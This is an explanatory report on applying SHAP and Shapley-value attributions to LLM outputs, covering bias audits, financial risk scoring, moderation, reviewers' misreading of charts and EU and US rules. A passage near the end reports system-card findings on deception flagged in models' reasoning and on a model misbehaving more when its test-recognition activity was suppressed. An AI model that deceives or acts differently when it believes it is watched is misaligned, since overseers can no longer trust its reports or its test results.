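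In this example, the reviewer should not approve using the assistant to reject applicants. The company could remove names before the assistant reads the applications, which would cut the rejection rate for people with career gaps and group A names from 70% to 40%. It would then have to repeat the test with the remaining clues. It should also check whether career gaps are more common in one group, because a penalty for gaps can affect groups unequally even when it doesn't depend on names.

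Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, examines whether SHAP would reliably prompt the right test. The study uses a version of the planted-cue test, putting known biases into LLMs and checking whether SHAP and methods that extract simple rules can find them. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, propose a bias audit based on explanations. They say that developers update their guardrails whenever researchers find a new weakness. A company that passes the name-swapping test should therefore repeat it whenever the model changes.

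### Dividing up a bank's risk score

The main experiment in *Shapley in Context* applies Shapley values to risk scores. US companies have to describe their main business risks in a section of their annual filing, the Form 10-K. Chen and Guo had GPT-5.2 read this section of several filings and rate each company's risk from 0 to 10. They treated the text under each risk heading as one part, used an empty text as the baseline, and computed the Shapley values 30 times.

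The first example is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. GPT-5.2 gave the bank's filing for 2022 an average score of 10.0. The last column of the table shows rank consistency, measured as the average number of places between a heading's rank in one run and its rank in the averaged results.

| Risk heading | Attribution | 95% interval | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92 to 4.15 | 0.00 |
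| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65 to 2.85 | 0.00 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89 to 1.03 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first, second and last places never changed. Chen and Guo describe the rankings as highly consistent, with minor fluctuations between headings whose values are close. That overstates the consistency of the three middle headings. If their order were random each time, the expected shifts in rank would be 1.00, 0.67 and 1.00, almost exactly what the researchers found, so the three are best treated as tied.

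The intervals also describe the average of 30 runs. Results from a single run vary about five and a half times as much, so someone who ran the calculation once could easily get anything from 0.6 to 1.5 for operational risk. The researchers were right to repeat the calculation, which took only about ten seconds each time. But all 30 runs used the same text and model, so they tested consistency only across repeated calls to the model, not across changes in wording or model version.

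In a faithfulness check, removing the highest-ranked headings changed the score much more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. This is decent evidence that the ranking reflects what GPT-5.2 responded to.

The attributions are much weaker evidence about the bank. Chen and Guo write that the score of 10.0 is consistent with the collapse and that the attributions captured its causes. But they also say the bank failed because rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds while its depositors, mostly start-ups, withdrew their money. Those are mainly market and liquidity risks, which ranked second in the attributions. Credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, ranked first, with a value almost 50% higher.

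Wells Fargo's filing for 2024 also scored 10.0. A score that reaches its maximum for both a bank about to fail and one of the largest banks in the country can't be a good predictor of failure. GPT-5.2 was released long after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, so it may have identified the bank and drawn on training data about its failure. A fairer test would hide the names and dates in filings from many banks, some of which later failed, and check whether the scores separate those banks from the survivors. Even then, a model might identify a famous filing from its wording.

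The comparison between the banks depends on the headings too. Wells Fargo has a separate heading for its mortgage business. When Chen and Guo sorted both filings under common headings, some of the mortgage text moved to credit risk, and the attribution for credit risk rose from 2.16 to 3.18. The attribution for regulatory and legal risk was 2.04 for Wells Fargo and 1.10 for Silicon Valley Bank, which fits Wells Fargo's long trouble with regulators after its 2016 fake-accounts scandal. A reader who knows about the scandal would find this result convincing but could have predicted it without SHAP.

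In the most practical example, the researchers used the previous year's filing from Crocs, the shoe company, as the baseline, so the attributions show which headings changed the score between 2020 and 2021. Financial and accounting risks had an attribution of +2.80, and risks from the economy had −0.70. Both values have explanations in the filings, since Crocs took on debt to buy another shoe brand and the threat from COVID-19 had eased. An analyst with a hundred filings to read could use such values to decide which sections to read first, and then check the text.

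Chen and Guo claim that Shapley values support risk management by helping a firm understand its model and, when the model's output is a measure of risk, by identifying where that risk comes from. However, the 4.04 for credit risk is a share of GPT-5.2's score, and it is a share of the bank's actual risk only to the extent that the score measures that risk.

For the first claim, the researchers prove that Shapley values respect certain rules of financial common sense. For example, if replacing a neutral word with "strong" never lowers a model's sentiment score, whatever the rest of the sentence, then "strong" can't get a negative attribution. But the proof assumes that the model already treats "strong" sensibly. A positive attribution doesn't show that it does, because the attribution is an average and can be positive even if the model gets the word wrong in some sentences. A firm can check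 whether its model follows such rules by testing it on a large set of sentence pairs that differ in one word.

### An LLM's view of inflation

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), Bank of England researchers Anesti, Hill and Joseph asked a version of GPT-3.5 about the surge in UK inflation after September 2021. The model's training data stopped that month, so it did not include the outcome.

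They wrote prompts that described real respondents to the Bank's inflation survey by age, income, housing and so on. Each prompt also gave recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. They then asked GPT-3.5 to choose the range that best described how much prices had risen over the past year. To compute the Shapley values, they set "absent" rates to zero, so the altered prompts still read normally.

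The table compares the results for February 2023 with what each group of prices would contribute to overall inflation, which is its weight in the official shopping basket multiplied by its inflation rate.

| Information in the prompt | Inflation rate | Shapley value | Weight × inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% and 9.8% | 6.18 | 2.4 |
| Energy | 88% | 2.79 | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 5% | 1.76 | 3.9 |

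(The Shapley values add up to 10.73, which fits the average answer of 10.76% reported elsewhere in the paper, although the paper's own table gives their sum as 11.73.)

The chart suggests that GPT-3.5 gives far too much weight to food prices and roughly the right weight to energy. Anesti and colleagues then varied one inflation rate at a time. The model's answer rose by 0.68 points for each extra point of food and restaurant inflation, four times the weight of those prices in the basket, which supports the chart's result for food. But for each extra point of energy inflation, the answer rose by three and a half times energy's weight in the basket, a strong overreaction that the chart doesn't show.

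The two results differ because energy inflation of 88% was far outside the range in which the answers rose steadily. The highest option on the survey was "more than 15%", which the researchers counted as 15.5%, so the answers had little room to keep rising. The Shapley value correctly describes the model's response to 88%. To learn how the model would respond to 5% or 10%, a reviewer would need the second experiment.

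Energy's Shapley value is 60% higher than its effect when the other rates are held at their long-run averages. The researchers take this as a sign that high food and energy prices reinforce each other in the model's answers.

People also overreact to food prices. In the Bank's survey, the average answer rose by about 0.3 points for each point of food and restaurant inflation, nearly twice the weight of those prices but less than half of GPT-3.5's response. The rest of the paper argues against using the model in place of human respondents, even with a correction. The correlation between the model's answer and the answer of the real person it was imitating was only 0.03. After adjusting for other characteristics, people aged 55 to 64 gave answers about five points higher than people aged 16 to 24, while the model's answers for the two groups hardly differed.

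An attribution computed on the 2023 model may not apply to its successors, so newer models need their own tests. When the researchers left out the inflation rates, the answers rose by about three points for each year of later release. Some of the affected models had the same official training cut-off, so information about the surge probably reached them through later fine-tuning.

### Uninformative words and content moderation

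Mohammadi (2024) also used Shapley values to ask whether LLMs can replace people, in this case in consumer research. In two experiments, one on product choice and one on cognitive biases, tokens that carried very little information had a disproportionate effect on the models' decisions, which Mohammadi calls "token noise".

Attributions are useful for finding uninformative words that may affect the model's choice, because few reviewers would think of testing such words. As with any token-level chart, some of the credit given to these words may come from the damage that removing tokens does to a sentence. To check, the reviewer can rewrite the uninformative words in several natural ways and count how often the choice changes. If harmless rewording often reverses the choice, the system is unreliable whatever the chart shows. If it rarely does, the attributions probably reflect the effect of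 broken sentences more than the model's decisions in normal use.

Attributions are also commonly applied to content moderation, where Ajayi and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values. Moderation systems usually return a score or a label, which avoids many of the difficulties of explaining free text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) studied commercial moderation services by masking words and computing SHAP values for each post. The researchers separately analysed harmless posts that a service had flagged and hate speech that it had missed, using SHAP charts to help them classify the failures by hand.

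Posts with known labels first showed that the services made mistakes, and SHAP then helped to explain them. This was the right order, because a SHAP chart can't reveal that a post was mislabelled. When a service misses an insult, all the words in the insult may have attributions close to zero.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined a harmful-content classifier based on RoBERTa. The classifier was highly accurate overall, but SHAP showed that it relied heavily on explicit words, and it had difficulty with indirect toxicity. A reviewer of a moderation system could test for this weakness with two sets of posts. The first would contain offensive words in harmless contexts, such as a victim quoting the abuse they received. The second would express contempt for a group without offensive words. The error rates on the two sets would measure the weakness that the attributions only suggest.

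### An entropy ratio for guardrails

Researchers at the University of Milan want to use Shapley values to measure whether guardrails work. They describe their method, the Focused SHAP Entropy Ratio, in Agenda Digitale, an Italian technology publication. The method uses the entropy of the attributions to the prompt's tokens, which is high when attribution is spread evenly across many tokens and low when it is concentrated in a few. The ratio measures how this entropy changes after a developer filters the prompt or restricts its vocabulary. The researchers suggest that these measurements could help certify guardrails in high-risk applications.

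Entropy alone can't show whether a guardrail has made a system safer. In the recruitment example, the name has 22% of the credit, the gap has 56% and the job requirements have 22%. If a guardrail caused the name and the gap to swap shares, the name would have 56%, which would be much more worrying. The entropy would stay the same, because it depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which part has which. Focusing on sensitive words would help, but a change in their influence still wouldn't show how often the system gives harmful replies.

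Certification is still a long way off because the test data came from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. CoLA is convenient for studying how attributions change, but grammar has little to do with whether a guardrail prevents discrimination or dangerous advice. To evaluate a guardrail, a company should run the same harmful and harmless requests with the guardrail on and off, and count the harmful replies and unnecessary refusals. The entropy ratio might then help to explain a surprising result.

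The researchers acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical for long prompts. They also argue that LLMs mix information from different tokens so thoroughly that crediting single tokens becomes less meaningful. They suggest that newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, may be easier to explain, but concede that nobody has fully demonstrated this.

### Looking inside the model

SHAP considers only a model's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the computation in between. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a technical paper by two Barclays researchers, applies mechanistic interpretability to LLMs in finance. Their 2025 preprint, *Beyond the Black Box*, described a series of experiments that they believed was the first application of its kind in finance. However, *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed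 applications in financial services.

In one experiment, Tatsat and Shater gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence, "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely". An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and they converted each layer's output into a prediction for the next word. The early layers favoured "fall" over "rise", and the later layers favoured "rise". SHAP could show that "good" made "rise" more likely, but not in which layers this happened.

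Other experiments used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The features researchers found in Google's Gemma models included some that seemed to concern credit risk and others connected with gender bias.

They used the bias features to flag loan applications. For each of five sentences, they calculated the share of active features that were related to bias:

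| Sentence (shortened) | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high-risk | 0.41 | Flagged |
| Male applicants are more responsible with repayments | 0.40 | Flagged |
| Denied because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.36 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score | 0.28 | Passed |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | Passed |

The method sorted all five invented sentences correctly, but five are too few to estimate its error rate. Even the harmless sentences had shares of 0.25 and 0.28, so the measure responds to a lot besides bias. The method also detects only biased language, so it could miss a lender that rejects more women than men with equal finances but gives each rejected woman a polite, neutral reason. To detect that, a reviewer would still need to swap the applicant's sex or name and compare the decisions.

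In a further experiment, Tatsat and Shater strengthened a feature associated with credit risk inside Gemma-2B while the model rated the sentiment of financial news. The number of "very positive" sentences that it labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral ones that it mistook for "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36. This shows that the feature can affect the ratings, which observing its activity alone would not show. Strengthening an unrelated feature by the same amount would be a useful control, because a general disturbance to the model might also have shifted the ratings.

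Internal analysis could help in the recruitment case. If researchers found a feature that responded to names from group A, they could suppress it and repeat the name-swapping test. If the 30-point difference disappeared, they would have good evidence that the bias depends on that feature and perhaps a way to reduce it, neither of which an attribution to the name can provide. They would still need the name-swapping test to measure the bias before and after the change, and other tests to check that suppressing the feature hadn't made the assistant worse at something else.

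These methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a company normally has only for models it can download and run itself. Tatsat and Shater experimented on GPT-2 and Gemma, and they list scale as a major challenge because analysing a large model's circuits by hand is infeasible. A reviewer whose company rents a commercial model through an interface can still run a SHAP analysis, as well as the name-swapping test, which needs only the assistant's verdicts.

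## How reviewers read and misread attribution charts

Reviewers usually see SHAP values as a chart, often without the replies behind it. In a token chart, red words raise the output score, blue words lower it, and stronger colours mean larger attributions. A scale above the text runs from the baseline to the score for the full prompt. By default, the SHAP text plot hides each word's number until the reader clicks the word, so many readers will see only the colours.

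In a SHAP chart, red marks the words that raised the output score, which doesn't necessarily measure danger. If the score is the probability that a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the red words made a refusal more likely.

A chart can quickly reveal a mistake. One review in SHAP's guide praises the Mel Brooks comedy *Life Stinks* for its tender side, but the sentiment model gives the review less than a 2% chance of being positive. "Stinks" has the largest attribution, −2.17. The model seems to have scored the title as criticism, and an analyst could check this by changing the title.

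Other values are harder to interpret. In the guide's review with the jokes that fall flat, "But" has the largest attribution, +2.49, ahead of "lovable" and "impressive". The word isn't praise, but it comes between a complaint and a compliment, so its value probably depends on the words around it.

The size of a coloured area can also mislead. SHAP shows several words as one block if it hasn't tested them separately or if they interact strongly. Another review has a red block of 82 tokens with a total attribution of +1.31, about half that of the single word "But". The block may also contain words with large effects in opposite directions.

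Colours aren't always comparable between charts. The Python package shapiq sets the strength of each colour by dividing the word's attribution by a maximum. Its documentation tells analysts to use the same maximum for every sentence they want to compare. If each chart uses its own maximum, a word with an attribution of 0.003 can look as red as one with 0.333.

### Common misreadings

Readers may interpret a large attribution as a real-world cause. For example, they may treat the career gap's 0.333 as evidence that people with career gaps do worse at the job. This mistake is especially tempting for readers who already suspect that they do.

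A word with little or no colour may still matter. Its effects may have cancelled out, or it may look pale only in comparison with the brightest word. A reader who sees an uncoloured system prompt should check whether the analysis included it.

A positive attribution for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the risk further. The analyst never tested a four-year career gap, and the assistant might be more lenient towards four years spent raising children than towards two unexplained years.

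Reviewers can also misread a chart by treating one explained reply as typical of the system. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) points out that methods for explaining single predictions aren't designed to give an overall view of a model. The SHAP library offers a makeshift overview by averaging the absolute attributions over many cases, but an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose all 2,000 applicants in the name-swapping test had group A names, and the name's attribution was 0.133 for the 400 with a career gap and zero for everyone else. The average would be only 0.027, although the name raises the rejection rate by 30 percentage points for those 400 people.

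### Data scientists using SHAP

Even professional data scientists misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built such problems into a dataset about people's incomes and watched 11 other data scientists explore it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model's actual workings.

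The participants had a printed tutorial and answered questions related to each problem. The researchers gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Age was set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
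| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

Most participants noticed two problems that hardly require a chart to find. Only four questioned the false spike in income at age 38 that the charts displayed. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

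Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important.

The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but didn't significantly change how ready for use they thought it was or how often they expressed suspicion. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above neutral. One person with a normal SHAP chart approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. This participant mistook an attribution for a fact about the world and then used it to justify the model.

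In a chart of a single prediction, 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant. Another 16.4% gave a partly correct description, 23.4% repeated the axis title, and 54.6% didn't understand it. Some participants expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which neither tool could do.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. The study is good evidence that people misunderstand the charts, but weaker evidence that the charts make people trust a model more, because every group in the survey saw charts. A group shown only the accuracy figures might have been just as willing to use the model.

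GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. People with more experience, or who read the charts more accurately, gave the model lower readiness ratings. Training reviewers might therefore help, although experienced people may simply be more cautious.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*HoT* (2025) tested people on a task similar to reviewing generated text. It asked 63 students to judge whether LLMs had answered maths and reading questions correctly. Some students saw highlights linking facts in the question to facts in the answer, and the others saw none. The LLMs added the highlights as they wrote, so these were not SHAP values.

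With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised 84.5% of the correct answers, compared with 78.8% without highlights, but their success at recognising wrong answers fell from 72.2% to 54.8%. Suppose students with the same success rates check 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct:

| Mistake | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct answer | 191 | 140 |
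| Accepting a wrong answer | 28 | 45 |

The total number of mistakes falls from about 220 to 185, which supports the paper's claim that highlights can improve overall accuracy when most answers are correct. At these rates, highlights reduce mistakes only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. A risk reviewer would probably still prefer the version without highlights, because accepting a harmful reply is usually worse than checking a harmless one twice. There is also better evidence that highlights make students worse at recognising wrong answers than that they help with correct ones, since the gain on correct answers is small compared with the variation between students and could be due to chance.

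*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study of explanations based on tables of data. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out. Each judged 15 students, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI system that was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a written text. SHAP supplied the values for the bar charts and texts.

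The AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

Bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and written explanations by 6.5, compared with no explanation. Highlighting had no statistically significant effect. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for bar charts of 1.2 to 20.7. The researchers tested bar charts and written explanations in a later round with a different AI system, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

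Written explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The explanations therefore did almost nothing to help this group tell good advice from bad.

Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. Participants had little reason to read on, since this was the easiest case and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. A chart may therefore get the least attention when a biased system gives the verdict the reviewer expected.

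In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy on a difficult task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that LLM-written explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

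Written explanations seem to make SHAP values easier to understand. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), over 100 people looked at a SHAP chart of a prediction about a battery's health and then read a chatbot's explanation of it. People who knew little about machine learning had trouble with the chart but could understand the text. Everyone saw the chart first, which may have made the text easier to follow. The survey measured clarity and effort. Like the survey of practitioners who used FeatureSHAP, it relied on ratings, and an explanation can get high ratings without helping anyone notice a mistake.

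None of these experiments tested SHAP token charts of an LLM's replies, so the results are only indirect evidence about them. A company that plans to rely on such charts could test them by giving its reviewers a mixture of acceptable and harmful replies, half with charts and half without, and comparing how many harmful replies they catch in each half. Measuring overall accuracy isn't enough, because it could improve while reviewers miss more of the harmful replies, as happens with the wrong answers in the calculation for 1,000 answers.

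### Charts in right-to-left languages

Reviewers also need to be able to read the words in the chart. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined SHAP and LIME plots for classifiers that detect hateful or offensive posts in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The attributions were correct, but the plots often displayed the letters in reverse order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, the plots also left the letters unjoined, which made words hard to recognise. Bars and scales still ran from left to right, although all four languages are written from right to left.

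To measure the problem, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels and had text-recognition software read them back. They calculated the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the original word. A rate of 0 means the software recovered every word, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost nothing.

They compared the standard plots with those from their own package, SHAP-RTL, which redraws the labels without changing the attributions. They also tested two versions of Matplotlib, the library that draws the labels.

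| Language | Standard plot, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | SHAP-RTL, either version | Standard plot, Matplotlib 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.136 | 0.147 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.361 | 0.344 |

SHAP-RTL made the labels about as readable as the software allowed. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu mostly reflect the software's limits, since it made similar errors on larger, correctly drawn words.

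Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixes most of the problem by itself, but it breaks a common workaround that rearranges the letters before plotting. The new version reverses them a second time without warning, which pushes the error rate above 0.8 in all four languages. An analyst who upgrades should have someone who reads the language check the plots.

Zia and Malik didn't test human readers. Hebrew letters don't join, so a patient reader could probably work out a reversed Hebrew word that the software couldn't recognise. Their package leaves the left-to-right layout unchanged and turns the labels into images, which screen readers can't read. The study covers bar charts and similar plots but not SHAP's coloured-text chart, which is a web page and doesn't use Matplotlib.

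### Who chose the example?

A provider can give a reviewer an accurate, readable chart that doesn't show the problem. The name's attribution is zero for the four in five applicants without a career gap. If the company picks three applications at random, there is a 51% chance that the name gets zero in all three charts. With 20 applications, the chance that it gets zero in every chart falls to about 1%.

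A company could make the assistant look fair without miscalculating any attributions. It could show charts only for applicants without career gaps, choose an output score that hardly distinguishes "recommended" from "not recommended", or divide the career gap into many tokens to shrink the name's attribution.

The company may not intend to mislead anyone. An employee preparing a presentation may pick the chart that is easiest to explain, and simple charts are less likely to show interactions such as the one between the name and the career gap.

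The reviewer should choose the prompts, or ask for a random sample plus the most concerning cases. The provider should fix the output score and the input parts before computing any attributions. If it has already made the charts, the reviewer should ask how many it made and how it chose the ones it presented. People can also manipulate explanations, so when much depends on a chart, someone independent of the provider should recompute it.

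## Reporting attributions in model documentation and to regulators

An outside analyst can recompute a chart only if the provider recorded how it made the original. The laws and official guidelines in the table deal with explaining or documenting AI systems, but none requires a company to use SHAP on an LLM.

| Rule | What it requires or advises | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations that use them the information they need to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
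| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk systems must explain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them and, for the most capable ones, assess serious risks | 2 August 2025 |
| US guidance on banks' model risk | Banks should manage the risks of their models, but the guidance excludes generative AI | 17 April 2026 |
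| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons | Already in force |

### The EU AI Act

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. A company that commissions a recruitment assistant and uses it on its own applicants would normally be both. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

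Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions for use must describe the technical features relevant to explaining the output and give deployers the information they need to interpret it.

Those instructions could include a SHAP chart, but Article 13 doesn't name SHAP or any other method. A provider could instead describe the results of a name-swapping test, from which a deployer would learn more about the assistant's limits. A chart with no guidance on how to read it would be a poor way to meet a requirement about interpretation, because many people in the survey by Kaur and colleagues misunderstood the score axis.

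The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, leaves the wording of Articles 13 and 86 unchanged but postpones the main rules for high-risk AI, including Article 13. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. For those products, the European Commission can also limit the duties in Article 13 where the other law gives equal protection.

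The Act also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, until their design changes significantly. A private company that starts using a recruitment assistant in November 2027 might therefore never have to write Article 13 instructions for it, although replacing the assistant's LLM with a newer one might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

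Article 86 gives rights to the person affected. Suppose a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. (Annex III systems for critical infrastructure are an exception.)

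The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear whether a rejected job applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

SHAP can supply only part of an Article 86 explanation. It divides the assistant's score among the input features, but can't show whether a recruiter read the application, followed the assistant's recommendation without checking it, or had other reasons for the rejection.

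Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU data protection law includes a right to an explanation of decisions made entirely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A leave-one-out effect or a replacement test is much closer to this than a Shapley value is.

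The developer of the underlying LLM has separate duties, which the amendments don't postpone. It must document how it trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce any risks that could affect society as a whole. These duties don't include explaining individual replies, so a company that builds a recruitment assistant can't expect the developer to supply attributions.

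The company can, however, use its contract with the developer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The company could sensibly ask for log-probabilities and advance notice of a new model version. This requirement starts on the same dates as Article 13, and the amendments add fines for companies that don't meet it.

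The European Union's amendments generally put the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcement when one company develops both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office can order the company to provide access to the system and explain it. It can also fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

### US banks and lenders

Until April 2026, US banks followed guidance on model risk that regulators had issued in 2011, six years before the paper that introduced SHAP. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

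The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that predicts loan defaults, but not GPT-5.2 rating the risks in a bank's annual filing. Chen and Guo propose Shapley values as a tool for managing the model risk of LLMs, but a bank that adopts their proposal can't claim that this guidance requires it.

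Despite the exclusion, a bank can't neglect the risks of its LLMs. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* explains that supervisors will criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law, but not merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

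*Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, warns that SHAP and similar techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept models that are harder to explain if the models perform better and banks have adequate safeguards. The paper advises supervisors and doesn't bind banks.

US lenders have a stricter duty towards the people they reject. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must send a notice of adverse action that gives the specific reasons for a rejection or tells the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on the rules, which doesn't mention SHAP, says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

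For lenders that use a points system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the largest shortfalls. For example, an applicant might get 20 points for income, where the average is 35, and 10 for payment history, where the average is 40. The shortfalls are 15 and 30, so payment history comes first. If the system simply adds up the points, SHAP values calculated with all applicants as the baseline are −15 and −30, which gives the same reasons in the same order.

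An LLM doesn't assign points to each factor, so this agreement doesn't hold for LLMs. Deleting the applicant's income from a prompt also compares the applicant with someone whose income is blank, not with an average applicant. A lender using an LLM would do better to replace each fact with typical values and count how often the decision changes.

Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP makes these notices arbitrary, because retraining the credit model in their example can change whether income or the debt-to-income ratio ranks as the main factor. The lender should know this, but it doesn't make the notice wrong, because their rankings are based on averages over many people, while a notice concerns one applicant and the version of the model that scored them.

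They also offer a disclosure template and argue that the instability is a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that providers must disclose under Article 13 of the EU AI Act. That reading seems too broad, because the provision concerns circumstances that could affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and two models can be equally accurate and still rank their features differently. Disclosing the instability is good practice even if the law doesn't require it.

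### System cards and explanation cards

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested it and relies heavily on measurements of what the model does. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported results on deception and test recognition that are not Shapley attributions. For *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a monitor to read the models' reasoning for signs of deception. It flagged 2.1% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 4.8% from the older o3. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved more often in some cases after researchers suppressed internal activity connected with recognising a test.

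*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar document for a single explanation. The provider tests which conclusions the explanation supports and states them in plain language, so the reader doesn't have to work them out.

In their simpler example, the provider tells a rejected loan applicant that 100 Deutschmarks in savings would have led to approval. On the card, the provider adds that any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants could make the advice invalid. The set of circumstances in which the advice holds is its region of stability. The researchers could read this region directly from the model because it was a decision tree, in which each yes-or-no question sets a clear limit.

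The SHAP card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Suppose a patient is 43 and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar values. If a chart of many patients shows higher SHAP values at higher ages, the doctor might also conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.

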